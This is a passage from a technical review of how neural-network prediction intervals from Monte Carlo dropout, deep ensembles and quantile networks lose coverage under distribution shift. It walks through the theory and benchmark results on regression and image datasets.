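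In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg cite several more recent methods that learn the dropout distribution in other ways, but they still conclude that dropout in general tends to underestimate model uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. A learned rate is one number per layer, fitted to source data, and it stays the same for unfamiliar inputs. It also does not measure how the prediction would change under a different network design. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a comparison that includes Concrete Dropout, explicitly leaves out this source of uncertainty.

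### Between clusters of data

Even at the right dropout rate, Monte Carlo dropout may be unable to put the uncertainty in the right places. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that in a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs, the dropout variance is a convex function of the input. Between any two points, the variance therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.2 at one cluster of data and 0.3 at another, it is at most 0.3 everywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap.

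In the formula for the 100 units, the variance is a sum of squared contributions plus, at most, a constant. Each contribution is a fixed weight times a ReLU output, which is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. The square of such a function is convex, and so is any sum of these squares. A convex function can't rise and then fall, so no change to the optimiser, the prior or the regularisation can make the variance peak in the middle.

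The condition about inputs is less restrictive than it sounds. When Gal and colleagues learned the dropout rates on standard regression datasets, the rate for the input layer always fell to almost zero. If dropout does apply to the inputs, the variance at the origin still can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it, though this is a weaker limit.

Foong and colleagues tested whether the fault lay with the network or with dropout by comparing dropout with two references for the exact posterior, on data in two separate clusters. One reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weights slowly but much more accurately. The other was the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width goes to infinity. Both references gave markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while dropout's uncertainty was no higher between the clusters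 than near the data.

The theorem does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. If the inputs are not dropped, some such network can match any continuous mean and variance over a bounded region as closely as desired. However, training did not produce such networks. With up to several hidden layers, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Even when Foong and colleagues started from weights that already gave high uncertainty between the clusters, further training removed it. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible.

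How much this lowers the coverage of a full prediction interval depends on the size of the model uncertainty relative to the noise. Suppose the noise estimate is right but the dropout estimate of model uncertainty is a tenth of the true value. A nominal 95% interval then covers 84% of outcomes if the true model uncertainty equals the noise, and 48% if it is three times the noise.

Foong and colleagues also tested whether the spread was useful for choosing data. On a 14-input dataset about ship propulsion, each method started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the example with the highest predicted variance. If high variance marks the inputs the model has learned least about, this should give lower errors than choosing at random. The errors below are scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

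| Hidden layers | Dropout, chosen by variance | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, chosen by variance | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Using the dropout variance to choose where to sample tripled the error in networks with one hidden layer and made little difference in deeper ones. Part of the reason was that the variance stayed high at clusters the method had already sampled heavily. Osband and colleagues describe the same failure of dropout variance to shrink as data are repeated.

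These experiments use few examples, and most use few input variables. With many input variables, the region strictly between training points can be a tiny part of the whole space, so the theorem applies directly to fewer new points.

### Good coverage with the wrong widths

A test of average coverage can miss this mismatch between spread and error. Sluijterman and colleagues simulated 250 training examples with a single input, most of them in two groups around −0.4 and 0.3, with few near zero. They compared dropout with a bootstrap, which trains many networks on resampled copies of the data and uses the variance between them. The intervals were meant to cover 80% of test points. Dropout intervals covered 83.1% and bootstrap intervals 86.8%, so dropout looked better calibrated.

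Dropout's confidence intervals were narrow near zero, where data were scarce, and wide around the two groups of data, the opposite of the bootstrap's. Over 100 repetitions both methods kept reasonable average coverage, but dropout's confidence intervals were unreliable in the sparse region. This problem didn't show in the prediction intervals because they also included a constant noise term and because most test points lay where data were plentiful. If a covariate shift moved more inputs into the sparse region, the intervals' actual coverage would no longer match that average.

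Dropout's average coverage was also good partly because it was tuned. Sluijterman and colleagues chose both p and τ by checking coverage on held-out source data, and they note that adjusting these two settings can give almost any coverage on such data. The bootstrap doesn't always do better than dropout. In a simulation where the noise varied with the input, the bootstrap's average coverage was closer to the nominal 90% (86% against dropout's 83%), but dropout's coverage at individual inputs was closer overall.

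The evidence that first made Monte Carlo dropout popular has a similar weakness. On ten standard datasets, Gal and Ghahramani reported that dropout assigned at least as much probability to held-out values as two rival methods. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that its predictions were also more accurate on nine of the ten, and that more accurate predictions raise this probability even when the uncertainty estimates are no better.

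Prediction intervals can have about the right average coverage even when their two variance terms are wrong. In a simulation based on Boston house prices, dropout and the bootstrap both gave 80% intervals with average coverage fairly close to 80%. Judging by the average widths, the spread made up roughly 80% of the total variance for dropout and 23% for the bootstrap. Dropout's confidence intervals contained the true function too often and the bootstrap's too rarely, so neither split was right. Both methods used a constant noise term, so only the spread could change on unfamiliar inputs. Intervals with similar average coverage on the source data could therefore respond very differently to a shift.

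## Why do ensemble members agree when they are wrong?

A deep ensemble estimates model uncertainty from the disagreement between several separately trained networks, so it can only detect errors that differ from one network to the next. Networks with the same design and training data also share some errors, and these do not widen the interval, however many networks the ensemble contains.

### How a deep ensemble builds its interval

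Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Each network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training minimises the average over all examples of

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of y under a normal distribution. The second term is large when the variance is too small for the errors. The first grows with the variance, so predicting a huge variance everywhere also gives a high loss.

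The networks all train on the full dataset and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own bootstrap sample, drawn from the data with replacement, but performance got worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

An ensemble's interval comes from a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the mixture of the networks' normal distributions. This variance is the sum of the noise variance and the model variance, as it is for dropout.

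Leaving out the noise variance harms ensemble intervals as much as it harms dropout intervals. On a large dataset of songs' release years, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to predict only the mean and built intervals from the spread of their predictions. The 80% intervals contained 20% of the test values. When the networks also learned the variance, coverage was close to nominal at every level tested. Noise may therefore account for most of the missing width.

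### Shared error and disagreement

Suppose someone trained the same network on the same data again and again, each time from a new random start. Let a(x) be the average of all these predictions at input x, and f(x) the true function. The error of member m is then

f_m(x) − f(x) = [a(x) − f(x)] + [f_m(x) − a(x)].

The first bracket is the same for every member, and the second differs between them. Averaging M members leaves the first bracket unchanged and divides the standard deviation of the second by √M. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels the first bracket, so the variance between members depends only on the second. As an ensemble grows, the first bracket therefore makes up more of its remaining error, and disagreement between members can't measure that part.

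Suppose there is no noise, the shared error varies from input to input with mean zero and standard deviation 2s, and the members scatter around a(x) with standard deviation s. Both are normal, and the interval is the ensemble mean ± 1.96s. With five members, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1/5) s = 2.05s, so the interval covers 66% of true values. With fifty members, the standard deviation is 2.00s and the coverage is 67%. Without the shared error, the five-member interval would cover practically every true value.

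In practice s is unknown and must be estimated from the ensemble's members. Five predictions can lie close together by chance, which makes the interval very narrow. The usual variance formula, which divides by M, also gives a value that is too small on average.

| Members | Coverage if s is known | Coverage if s is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 56% |
| 10 | 67% | 62% |
| 50 | 67% | 66% |
| No limit | 67% | 67% |

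Extra members help by making the estimate of s more reliable, but they can't raise coverage above 67% because the intervals don't account for the error that all members share.

Results from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fit this pattern. On the concrete-strength data, an ensemble that estimated uncertainty only from the spread of its members' predictions had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 16.1 with five members and 9.0 with ten. A single network with a learned variance scored 3.2. The ensemble's typical prediction error was 5.73 with five members and 5.76 with ten, so adding five more networks did not make the predictions more accurate. These data contain noise, so not all of the remaining error is shared error in the sense used here.

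### The neural operator claim

*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026) uses neural operators, which are networks that turn one whole field of values into another, to predict a map of a chip's temperature from maps of its conductivity, heat sources and cooling. Each network was trained on 800 simulations and tested on simulations of the same kind, so there was no shift. The simulator is deterministic, so an interval based only on the spread has no noise to account for.

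Intervals of two standard deviations to either side of the prediction covered 52% of temperatures for an ensemble of five networks and 77% for Monte Carlo dropout. The target was 90%, but intervals of that width would cover about 95% if the errors were normal and their standard deviation were estimated correctly, so both methods fell further short than the target suggests. Chin concludes that ensembles of highly accurate networks need many more members for reliable coverage, but tested only ensembles with five members.

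The accuracy figures in the same study suggest shared error instead. The members' average error was about 4.37%, and their combined prediction had an error of 4.17%. If the members' errors had been independent, averaging five of them would have reduced the error to about 2%. By the split above, these figures imply that the shared error is roughly 2.8 times the members' scatter. At that ratio, coverage would be only about 52% even with an unlimited number of members.

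We can also work backwards from the measured coverage, assuming that small-sample error in the spread lowered it as much as possible. The ratio is then about 2.2, and an ensemble with unlimited members would have 63% coverage. Both calculations are rough because they assume normal errors and the same ratio across the whole temperature map, but neither gives coverage close to 90%.

Dropout covered more because its intervals were wider, 0.021 on average against 0.013, while its predictions were about as accurate. That width depends on the dropout rate, which was 5%. The intervals were also badly placed. Intervals with a constant width of 0.019, set from the errors on 200 held-out simulations, covered 89%, while dropout intervals were wider on average but missed about twice as often.

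### Where the shared error comes from

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate two sources of error that all members share. One is the training sample, since a different sample from the same population would have shifted every member's predictions. The other is bias, the error that would remain after averaging over many training samples. Even a network flexible enough to represent the true function can be biased, because regularisation keeps it from following rapid changes in that function. Disagreement between networks trained on the same dataset does not measure either source.

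Jiménez and colleagues tested deep ensembles on simulated data. On the left of the input range, the true function oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise, while on the right the function is simple and the noise is large. On the left, the ensemble members agreed closely but missed the true function. To measure the effect of the training sample, the researchers drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks was larger than the variance within an ensemble trained on one dataset. Ensembles trained on bootstrap samples also underestimated this total variance. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating such estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds.

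Some of the shared error can still enter the interval through the noise term. For a fixed mean prediction, the training loss is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error at that input, which is the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. In the simulation, the ensemble's noise estimate on the left was far too high. This counts error in the mean as noise, but it can protect coverage on source data. It may not protect coverage on new inputs, because the networks learned σ² only from errors on the training data.

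Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account of ensembles. They trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted copies of a dataset and compared the uncertainty due to the reweighting with that due to random initial weights and data order. Across four image and text classification tasks, the reweighting contributed 0.21 to 0.55 times as much uncertainty as the training randomness. On this evidence, a deep ensemble captures most of the uncertainty that comes from limited data and random training.

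If similar proportions held for variances in regression, adding the missing part would widen the intervals by 10% to 25%, which would be useful but much too little to cover a shared error twice as large as the scatter. The two papers are compatible because Jain and Bates's theory assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly. It also describes the limit of large datasets, so it leaves out the bias that Jiménez and colleagues emphasise.

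### Agreement outside the data

Outside the training range, ensemble members can all make the same wrong extrapolation. Suppose that five ReLU networks, rather than the one in the earlier example, fit x² on inputs from −3 to 3. All five pass through the correct value of 9 at x = 3, and their last linear pieces have slopes of 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2. The slopes are similar because the same training points near the edge determine them. At x = 6 the networks predict between 26.4 and 27.6, so the 95% interval from their spread is 27 ± 0.8. The true value is 36, and training more networks from new random starts would not correct the error, because they would also continue in a nearly straight line where x² curves upward.

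However, Lawal and colleagues point out that ReLU networks can also diverge from one another beyond the data, so disagreement marks an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to extrapolate differently. In the example, slopes between 3 and 9 would have given a far wider interval with much the same average prediction.

Under a pure conditional shift, the members' agreement is an even weaker sign of accuracy. Each network's output depends only on its inputs and its fixed weights, so for a given reading from the ageing air-quality sensor, the members would make the same predictions as before and disagree by the same amount. If the distribution of readings hasn't changed either, the average width of the intervals stays the same, however large the errors become.

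### Does disagreement rise when the data shift?

In early experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. As they added members to the ensemble, it became much less certain about the letters, while Monte Carlo dropout remained confident about some of them.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) measured how much the members of 13 image-classifier ensembles disagreed on familiar and shifted images. Members disagreed more on the shifted images, but each network's own uncertainty was also higher there. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty per network, disagreement was almost the same. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. In a separate check, exact Bayesian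 inference did give higher variance on shifted data after a similar adjustment, so a better estimate of model uncertainty could have shown the difference.

Ensembles that combined different architectures, which should make the members more diverse, were no more robust to shift than single networks that were equally accurate on familiar images. This may be because different architectures still learn from the same training data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds that, in ensembles of very flexible models, the variance between members differs from established measures of uncertainty.

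Results from classification may not carry over to regression, where predictions can diverge without limit. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) created a shift in two regression datasets by holding out the rows with the most extreme values of two inputs for testing. They scaled the target to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average variances for a deep ensemble.

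| Dataset | Noise variance, before → after | Variance between members, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| California | 0.010 → 0.031 | 0.001 → 0.386 |
| Diabetes | 0.026 → 0.026 | 0.000 → 0.001 |

On the California data, the variance between members rose several hundredfold, far more than the noise variance did. This is evidence against the idea that disagreement only repeats what single networks already show, although Blørstad and colleagues, unlike Abe and colleagues, did not compare inputs with equal noise estimates. The rise was also too large, since the average variance of 0.386 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.62, while the typical prediction error was about 0.18. A few extreme inputs may account for much of that average.

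On the diabetes data, disagreement between ensemble members barely changed. Removing a few extreme rows may have done little harm to the predictions, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Still, the same procedure barely widened the intervals on one dataset and widened them far too much on another, so the size of the disagreement isn't a direct measure of the size of the error.

### Right order, wrong scale

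Even when intervals are too narrow, their widths can show which predictions are most likely to be wrong. Lawal and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error. Under the most severe shifts in their benchmark, a five-member ensemble had a median correlation of 0.65 across seven datasets and a mean of 0.52, although its nominal 95% intervals covered only 60% of the true values on average. Two quantile methods based on decision trees had median correlations of 0.22 and 0.23.

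The x² example shows how both can be true. At x = 9, the five networks predict 45 on average, with an interval of ± 1.7, but the true value is 81. The interval is twice as wide as at x = 6, and the error is four times as large. Both the spread among members and their shared error grow with distance from the data, so the widths rank the two errors correctly, although neither interval comes near its true value.

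A wrong scale is easier to repair than a wrong ranking because multiplying every interval by the same factor can correct it. Suppose four predictions have errors of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their intervals have half-widths of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Doubling the intervals covers all four values, with an average half-width of 5. If the half-widths were 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the intervals would have to be eight times as wide to cover all four values, and the average half-width would be 20. The narrowest interval would determine the factor, and the other three would become much wider than necessary.

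If errors are normal and exceed the estimated scale by the same factor everywhere, raising coverage from 60% to 95% would require intervals about 2.3 times as wide. Lawal and colleagues did not test any rescaling of the ensemble, and they note that a factor fitted on source data might not transfer to the target data. Transfer is doubtful because the ensemble already covered 96% of source points on average, so source data would suggest a factor close to one.

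A few labelled target points could give a better factor if they resemble the inputs still to come. In the x² example, the interval at x = 6 needs to be about 11 times as wide to reach the true value, and the one at x = 9 about 22 times as wide. A factor learned at x = 6 would still leave the interval at x = 9 much too narrow.

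## How far does coverage fall when the shift is controlled?

Researchers can measure the loss of coverage directly by deciding in advance how the target data will differ from the source data, then counting how often the intervals contain the true value in each. Of the three main benchmarks that include neural prediction intervals, the first tested its regression intervals only on unshifted data, the second left out dropout, and the third tested all three methods under two degrees of shift.

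### Nine regression tasks without a shift

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on nine standard regression datasets. For the ensemble, they trained 40 ordinary networks and used the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the 40 predictions as bounds. For dropout, they ran a network 200 times on each input and discarded the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of the outputs. Both intervals reflect only the spread of the predictions and do not account for noise.

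Coverage averaged 63% for the ensemble and 60% for dropout, although the training and test data came from the same distribution. On wine quality, protein structure and power-plant output, both methods covered only 36% to 43%. Linear regression covered 94% of the wine ratings, with intervals four times as wide as the ensemble's. On simulated ship turbines, which have little noise, the ensemble covered 80% and dropout 92%. The missing noise term probably accounts for much of the shortfall.

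Interval width doesn't explain all of the difference in coverage. On a dataset of yacht hulls, the ensemble's intervals covered 92% of the true values and dropout's only 39%, although dropout's were wider on average. Either dropout's predictions were less accurate on this dataset or its intervals were wide for the wrong inputs. Kompa and colleagues chose each network's settings by prediction error alone, as many practitioners do, so their tuning did nothing to correct intervals that were too narrow or too wide.

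The tests under shift used image classifiers. Instead of an interval, these return the smallest set of labels whose predicted probabilities add up to at least 95%. On handwritten digits, the ensemble's sets contained the right digit 99.8% of the time for ordinary test images and 52% on average for rotated ones. The average set grew from 1.04 digits to 2.09, far too little to maintain coverage. On small colour photographs shifted sideways, however, the ensemble's sets still contained the right label 98% of the time.

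Kompa and colleagues conclude that popular methods do not give good coverage under moderate shift, but for regression they extrapolated this from classifiers. The classifiers' label sets used the full predicted probabilities, whereas the regression intervals left out the noise, so neither experiment shows how a complete regression interval performs when the data change.

### Twelve image datasets

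Gustafsson and colleagues tested prediction intervals on 12 datasets of small images, with a single number to predict for each image. Two datasets have no shift, four are synthetic variants with a deliberate shift, and six use real images. The intervals had a nominal coverage of 90%. The methods included a quantile network, an ensemble of five networks whose intervals came only from the spread of their predictions, and a deep ensemble of five networks that also predicted the noise. The benchmark did not include Monte Carlo dropout.

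Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues calibrated every method on held-out source images. They widened or narrowed all the intervals by the same constant at each end, as CQR does, until they covered exactly 90% of those images. This corrected for overfitting or a missing noise term, at least on average, so the losses below are additional. Coverage is in percent.

| Task | Difference between source and target data | Quantile network | Ensemble, spread only | Deep ensemble |
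|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | None | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cell count, tails | Source has 51–150 cells, target 1–200 | 52 | 50 | 59 |
| Cell count, gap | Source lacks 50–150 cells | 64 | 68 | 71 |
| Chair angle | None | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Chair angle, tails | Source has 15–75°, target 0–90° | 66 | 61 | 62 |
| Chair angle, gap | Source lacks 30–60° | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| Regional wealth | Different African countries | 82 | 87 | 87 |
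| Heart volume | Contracted hearts, then filled ones | 71 | 71 | 80 |
| Brain tumour size | Different scans | 88 | 88 | 87 |
| Skin lesion size | Austria, then Australia | 72 | 74 | 82 |
| Area of cell nuclei | Different hospitals and staining | 68 | 81 | 55 |
| Area of buildings | Two US cities, then rural Austria | 76 | 77 | 81 |

On the synthetic datasets, average coverage understates how badly the intervals did on unfamiliar values. If cell counts are evenly spread from 1 to 200, half of the target images in the "tails" test lie inside the source range. Assuming the deep ensemble covered 90% of those, its overall coverage of 59% implies that it covered only about 27% of the images outside the range. The same calculation gives about 5% for chairs. In the two "gap" tests, where the unfamiliar values lie between familiar ones, it gives higher but still poor coverage, 52% for cells and 39%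 for chairs.

These estimates assume that coverage stays at 90% inside the source range. A further test by Gustafsson and colleagues supports this assumption for the cell counts. They kept the deep ensemble's predictions only for images that resembled its training data, which made up 54% of the total. The intervals for those images covered 88% of the true counts.

They also built three intermediate versions of the "tails" test for cells, with progressively wider target ranges, and coverage fell at every step. Part of that decline occurred because the share of target images outside the source range rises from about a fifth in the narrowest of these versions to a half in the full test. Average coverage would therefore have fallen even if the intervals had been equally bad on every image outside the source range.

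On the real datasets, no method reached 90% on any of the six. The quantile network averaged 76%, the spread-only ensemble 80% and the deep ensemble 79%. Coverage fell least on brain tumours, where a random division of the scans had created only a slight shift. Datasets on which prediction error rose more from source to target images generally lost more coverage, with the cell nuclei as the clear exception. Apparent similarity between source and target was a worse guide, and not a reliable one. Gustafsson and colleagues replaced the Austrian countryside in the building task with Vienna and then with a county in Washington State, expecting that the shift might be smaller, but found no clear trend in coverage.

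On the cell nuclei, the deep ensemble's intervals were wider on source images than the spread-only ensemble's (1,109 pixels against 853), yet they covered only 55% of the target values, while the spread-only ensemble's covered 81%. Gustafsson and colleagues have no clear explanation. The learned noise estimates may have shrunk on images with unfamiliar staining. Single networks that predicted their own noise covered 59%, which at least fits that explanation.

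A user might accept low average coverage if the method could identify which inputs to reject. Gustafsson and colleagues rejected any image on which the deep ensemble's predictions differed from one another more than they did on 95% of held-out source images. On chair angles with missing tails, this rejected 23% of the images, and coverage rose from 62% to 75% on the rest. On heart volumes, it rejected 31%, and coverage fell from 80% to 76% on the rest. Rejecting images with unfamiliar internal features worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets, but on heart volumes it rejected 35% of the images and did not change coverage.

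All of these networks use the same architecture and training settings, and the images are only 64 by 64 pixels. Results also varied between repeated runs. The quantile network's 76% on the building task, for instance, has a spread of nine percentage points, so small differences between columns of the table mean little.

### Seven engineering datasets, three degrees of shift

The October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues covers all three neural methods and includes noise terms in both the dropout and ensemble intervals. Every network had two hidden layers of ReLU units. Dropout used 100 runs, the ensemble used five networks, and the quantile network predicted the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Lawal and colleagues tuned all settings on source data only and repeated everything five times.

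All seven datasets except the engine data have a variable that defines the shift, such as the age of the concrete or the temperature at the power plant. The test without shift splits the source data at random. In the mild shift, rows with high values of the variable are more likely to land in the target set, but the two sets overlap. For the engine data, the source set in the mild shift contains only a few engines with the new kind of fault. In the severe shift, all the target data lie beyond a threshold or in a new operating regime. The table gives average coverage across the datasets, in percent, for nominal 95% intervals.

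| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 90 | 85 | 77 | 46 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96 | 93 | 85 | 65 |
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 81 | 60 |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, the loss of coverage was not statistically significant for any of the three neural methods under the mild shift, but it was for all three under the severe shift. The deep ensemble went from missing 4% of values to missing 40%.

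The intervals widened under the severe shift, but much less than the errors grew. Without a shift, the three methods had a root-mean-square error of about 5% of the target's range. Under the severe shift, it was 23% for dropout, 36% for the ensemble and 39% for the quantile network. The average interval widths, in the same order, were 31%, 41% and 27% of the range. A correct 95% interval for normal errors of a constant size is 3.9 times as wide as the root-mean-square error, but these were 1.4, 1.1 and 0.7 times as wide. The ratios are rough because a few datasets with huge errors dominate the averages, but they rank the methods in the same order as coverage does. Dropout had narrower intervals than the ensemble but covered more because its predictions were more accurate.

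### Who bears the misses under a mild shift

Under the mild shift, dropout's average coverage was 93%, close to the 95% target, but its coverage was lower in some groups of data. Lawal and colleagues divided each target set into three to five groups, such as bands of humidity for the power plant and bands of age for concrete, and recorded the coverage of the worst group. For all three neural methods, worst-group coverage was eight to ten points below the average. The deep ensemble missed 19% of true values in its worst group, nearly four times the intended 5%.

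Some of that gap is chance, since the worst of several groups will look worse than average even if the true coverage is the same in all of them. If true coverage were 91%, the worst of five groups of 400 points would typically show about 89%, and the worst of three groups of 50, roughly what the small yacht dataset provides, would show about 88%. Chance alone wouldn't bring the ensemble down to 81%.

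For concrete, yachts and ship turbines, the groups are bands of the shift variable. Coverage is low in the bands furthest from the source data, such as the oldest concrete and the fastest ships. A shift that is mild on average can be severe for part of the data, as in the opening example, where the power plant's intervals were good in cool hours and poor in hot hours.

### Extrapolation, conditional shift and the size of the error

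The severe shift takes two forms. In five datasets, every target point is an extrapolation. In the other two, the engines and the air-quality sensor, the inputs overlap with the source data but their relation to the output changes, which is called conditional shift. Across the 11 methods that always return an interval, including non-neural ones, average coverage was 46% under extrapolation and 81% under conditional shift. Lawal and colleagues conclude that the type of shift mattered more than the method.

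But the two groups also differ in how much the predictions deteriorated. The third column below gives the median growth in prediction error across the 11 methods. The last column gives the calculated coverage of a 95% interval if errors were normal with mean zero and grew by that factor while the interval kept its old width.

| Prediction | Source data, then target data | Growth in error | Coverage without widening |
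|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | Coolest 75% of hours, then hottest 25% | 1.4-fold | 84% |
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old, then older | 3.6-fold | 41% |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing ratio up to 25%, then 40% | 5.6-fold | 27% |
| Wear of ship turbines | Up to 21 knots, then 24–27 knots | 14-fold | 11% |
| Resistance of yacht hulls | Lower speeds, then higher speeds | 70-fold | 2% |
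| Remaining life of engines | One kind of fault, then a second kind too | 1.4-fold | 84% |
| Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004, then after | 2-fold | 67% |

The last column averages 33% for the five extrapolations and 76% for the two conditional shifts. The measured gap, from 46% to 81%, is slightly smaller, so the size of the errors could explain all of it. These data are therefore weak evidence that conditional shift is milder in itself, especially since only two datasets have it and errors grew modestly in both. A sensor that aged faster could produce a conditional shift as bad as the shift in the yacht data.

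As a baseline for the neural methods, the same calculation gives about 45% coverage over all seven datasets for an interval that never widened. The quantile network covered 46%, the ensemble 60% and dropout 65%. This fits how the methods are built, since only the quantile network has no term for model uncertainty. The comparison is rough because each method's errors grew by a different amount and the quantile network started from 90% coverage instead of 95%.

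The rank correlation of 0.74 between growth in error and loss of coverage is consistent with this. If a method's error grows seventyfold, small differences in how it builds its intervals hardly matter compared with whether its extrapolation happens to suit the physics. In the building data, heating load rises with the glazing ratio, to an average of 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre at 40%. The deep ensemble continued the trend from lower ratios and predicted 24.5. Methods based on decision trees can't continue a trend and stayed at 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. The ensemble's nearly straight continuation suited this dataset but not the x² example.

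### Tuning on source data

Engineers usually tune a method that performs badly, but before deployment they can tune it only on source data. Lawal and colleagues measured whether the improvements carried over to shifted data. For each of eight methods, they tried up to 12 settings and kept the one with the best (lowest) interval score on held-out source data. The score is the width of the interval plus, at the 95% level, 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. An interval 10 units wide scores 10 if it contains the true value and 50 if it misses by one unit.

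Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and repetition, they compared the improvement on the held-out source data with the improvement on test data.

| Test data | Rank correlation | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Mild shift | 0.40 | 58% of cases |
| Severe shift | 0.04 | 49% of cases |

Tuning helped about as often under a mild shift as without one, because the source data still contained examples from the whole target range. Under the severe shift it was no better than chance, because source data can't be used to test a setting outside the range they cover.

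The settings still mattered in individual cases, although their average effect was near zero. For the Gaussian process, the settings chosen using source data lowered coverage on the ship turbines from 100% to 80% and raised it on the heating data from 8% to 48%. Tuning did not cause the general failure, since average coverage across the 11 methods under the severe shift ranged from 37% to 73% with default settings and from 40% to 75% with tuned settings.

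### No detectable ranking

Judging by the averages, dropout seems to be the best of the neural methods, followed by the ensemble and then the quantile network. Lawal and colleagues tested whether such differences were systematic by ranking the 11 methods on each dataset by interval score. If no method were better than the others, each should have an average rank close to 6. Under the severe shift, the average rank was 4.9 for dropout, 6.0 for the ensemble and 7.0 for the quantile network. If all 11 methods were equally good, differences at least this large among them would arise by chance 63% of the time. The test found no systematic difference under the mild shift or without a shift either.

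With only seven datasets, such a test can miss real differences, so it doesn't show that the methods are equal. But their ranking changed from one dataset to the next. The deep ensemble had the best score on the heating data and the quantile network on the power plant. With default settings, dropout was best on the heating data and the air-quality sensor, but after tuning it was best on neither. Among methods that always gave a prediction, the highest average coverage was 75%, for a conformalised Gaussian process, which is still far below the nominal level.

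The percentages depend on the choice of datasets and thresholds. Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests. Each dataset has one shift variable with one threshold, and Lawal and colleagues capped the training sets at 3,000 rows. A lower threshold for yacht speed or a milder winter would have changed the averages, so 46%, 60% and 65% describe these seven situations rather than the methods in general. The large drop under extrapolation is a safer conclusion than any of the exact figures.

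### Other recent benchmarks

In the engineering benchmark, the ensemble had larger errors than dropout, but the order was reversed in a January 2026 test on housing data. Under the shift that Blørstad and colleagues created in the California data, dropout's error rose from about 0.10 to 0.54 on the scaled target, while the deep ensemble's rose only to 0.18.

Under the housing shift, the average model variance from dropout rose from 0.013 to 0.176. Together with the noise, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.48, not far below the actual error. On the smaller diabetes dataset, the model variance rose only from 0.027 to 0.029. Blørstad and colleagues summarise calibration over many nominal levels in a measure that penalises coverage above the level as much as coverage below it, so the measure doesn't show how often a 95% interval missed.

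Researchers often create a shift in molecular data by testing on scaffolds (the core ring structures of molecules) that are absent from the training data. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested 90% intervals this way and found that Monte Carlo dropout consistently covered less than 90%. Conformal intervals covered about 91% in the same test, so an unfamiliar scaffold is evidently a milder shift than an unfamiliar ship speed.

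The ranking of methods also changes between molecular datasets. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) compared methods on 22 datasets about how drugs behave in the body. An ensemble of several dropout networks gave the most consistent results. A method based on decision trees performed best on many datasets but did poorly on others.

*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that few earlier materials studies had compared uncertainty methods under realistic shifts, and it proposes new measures of how closely uncertainty follows the actual error. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) similarly compared uncertainty with error in predictions of cargo ships' power consumption. They replaced a model's predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain predictions, and recorded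 how quickly the total error fell.

Such measures are useful for deciding which predictions a person should check, but they can't detect undercoverage, because intervals can rank the errors correctly and still be much too narrow.

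## How far does coverage fall in forecasting as time passes?

A forecasting model predicts values for a period after its training data, so its intervals can become too narrow if its errors grow after training. In one comparison on 12 datasets, 90% intervals from quantile networks covered 84% of later values on average. For an air-quality sensor in its first winter, a deep ensemble's 95% intervals covered 77% to 84% of values each month. Published coverage figures for Monte Carlo dropout go as low as 13%, but a missing noise term probably explains much of that shortfall, and the 13% figure is also based on a much stricter definition of coverage.

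### Trends, seasons and breaks

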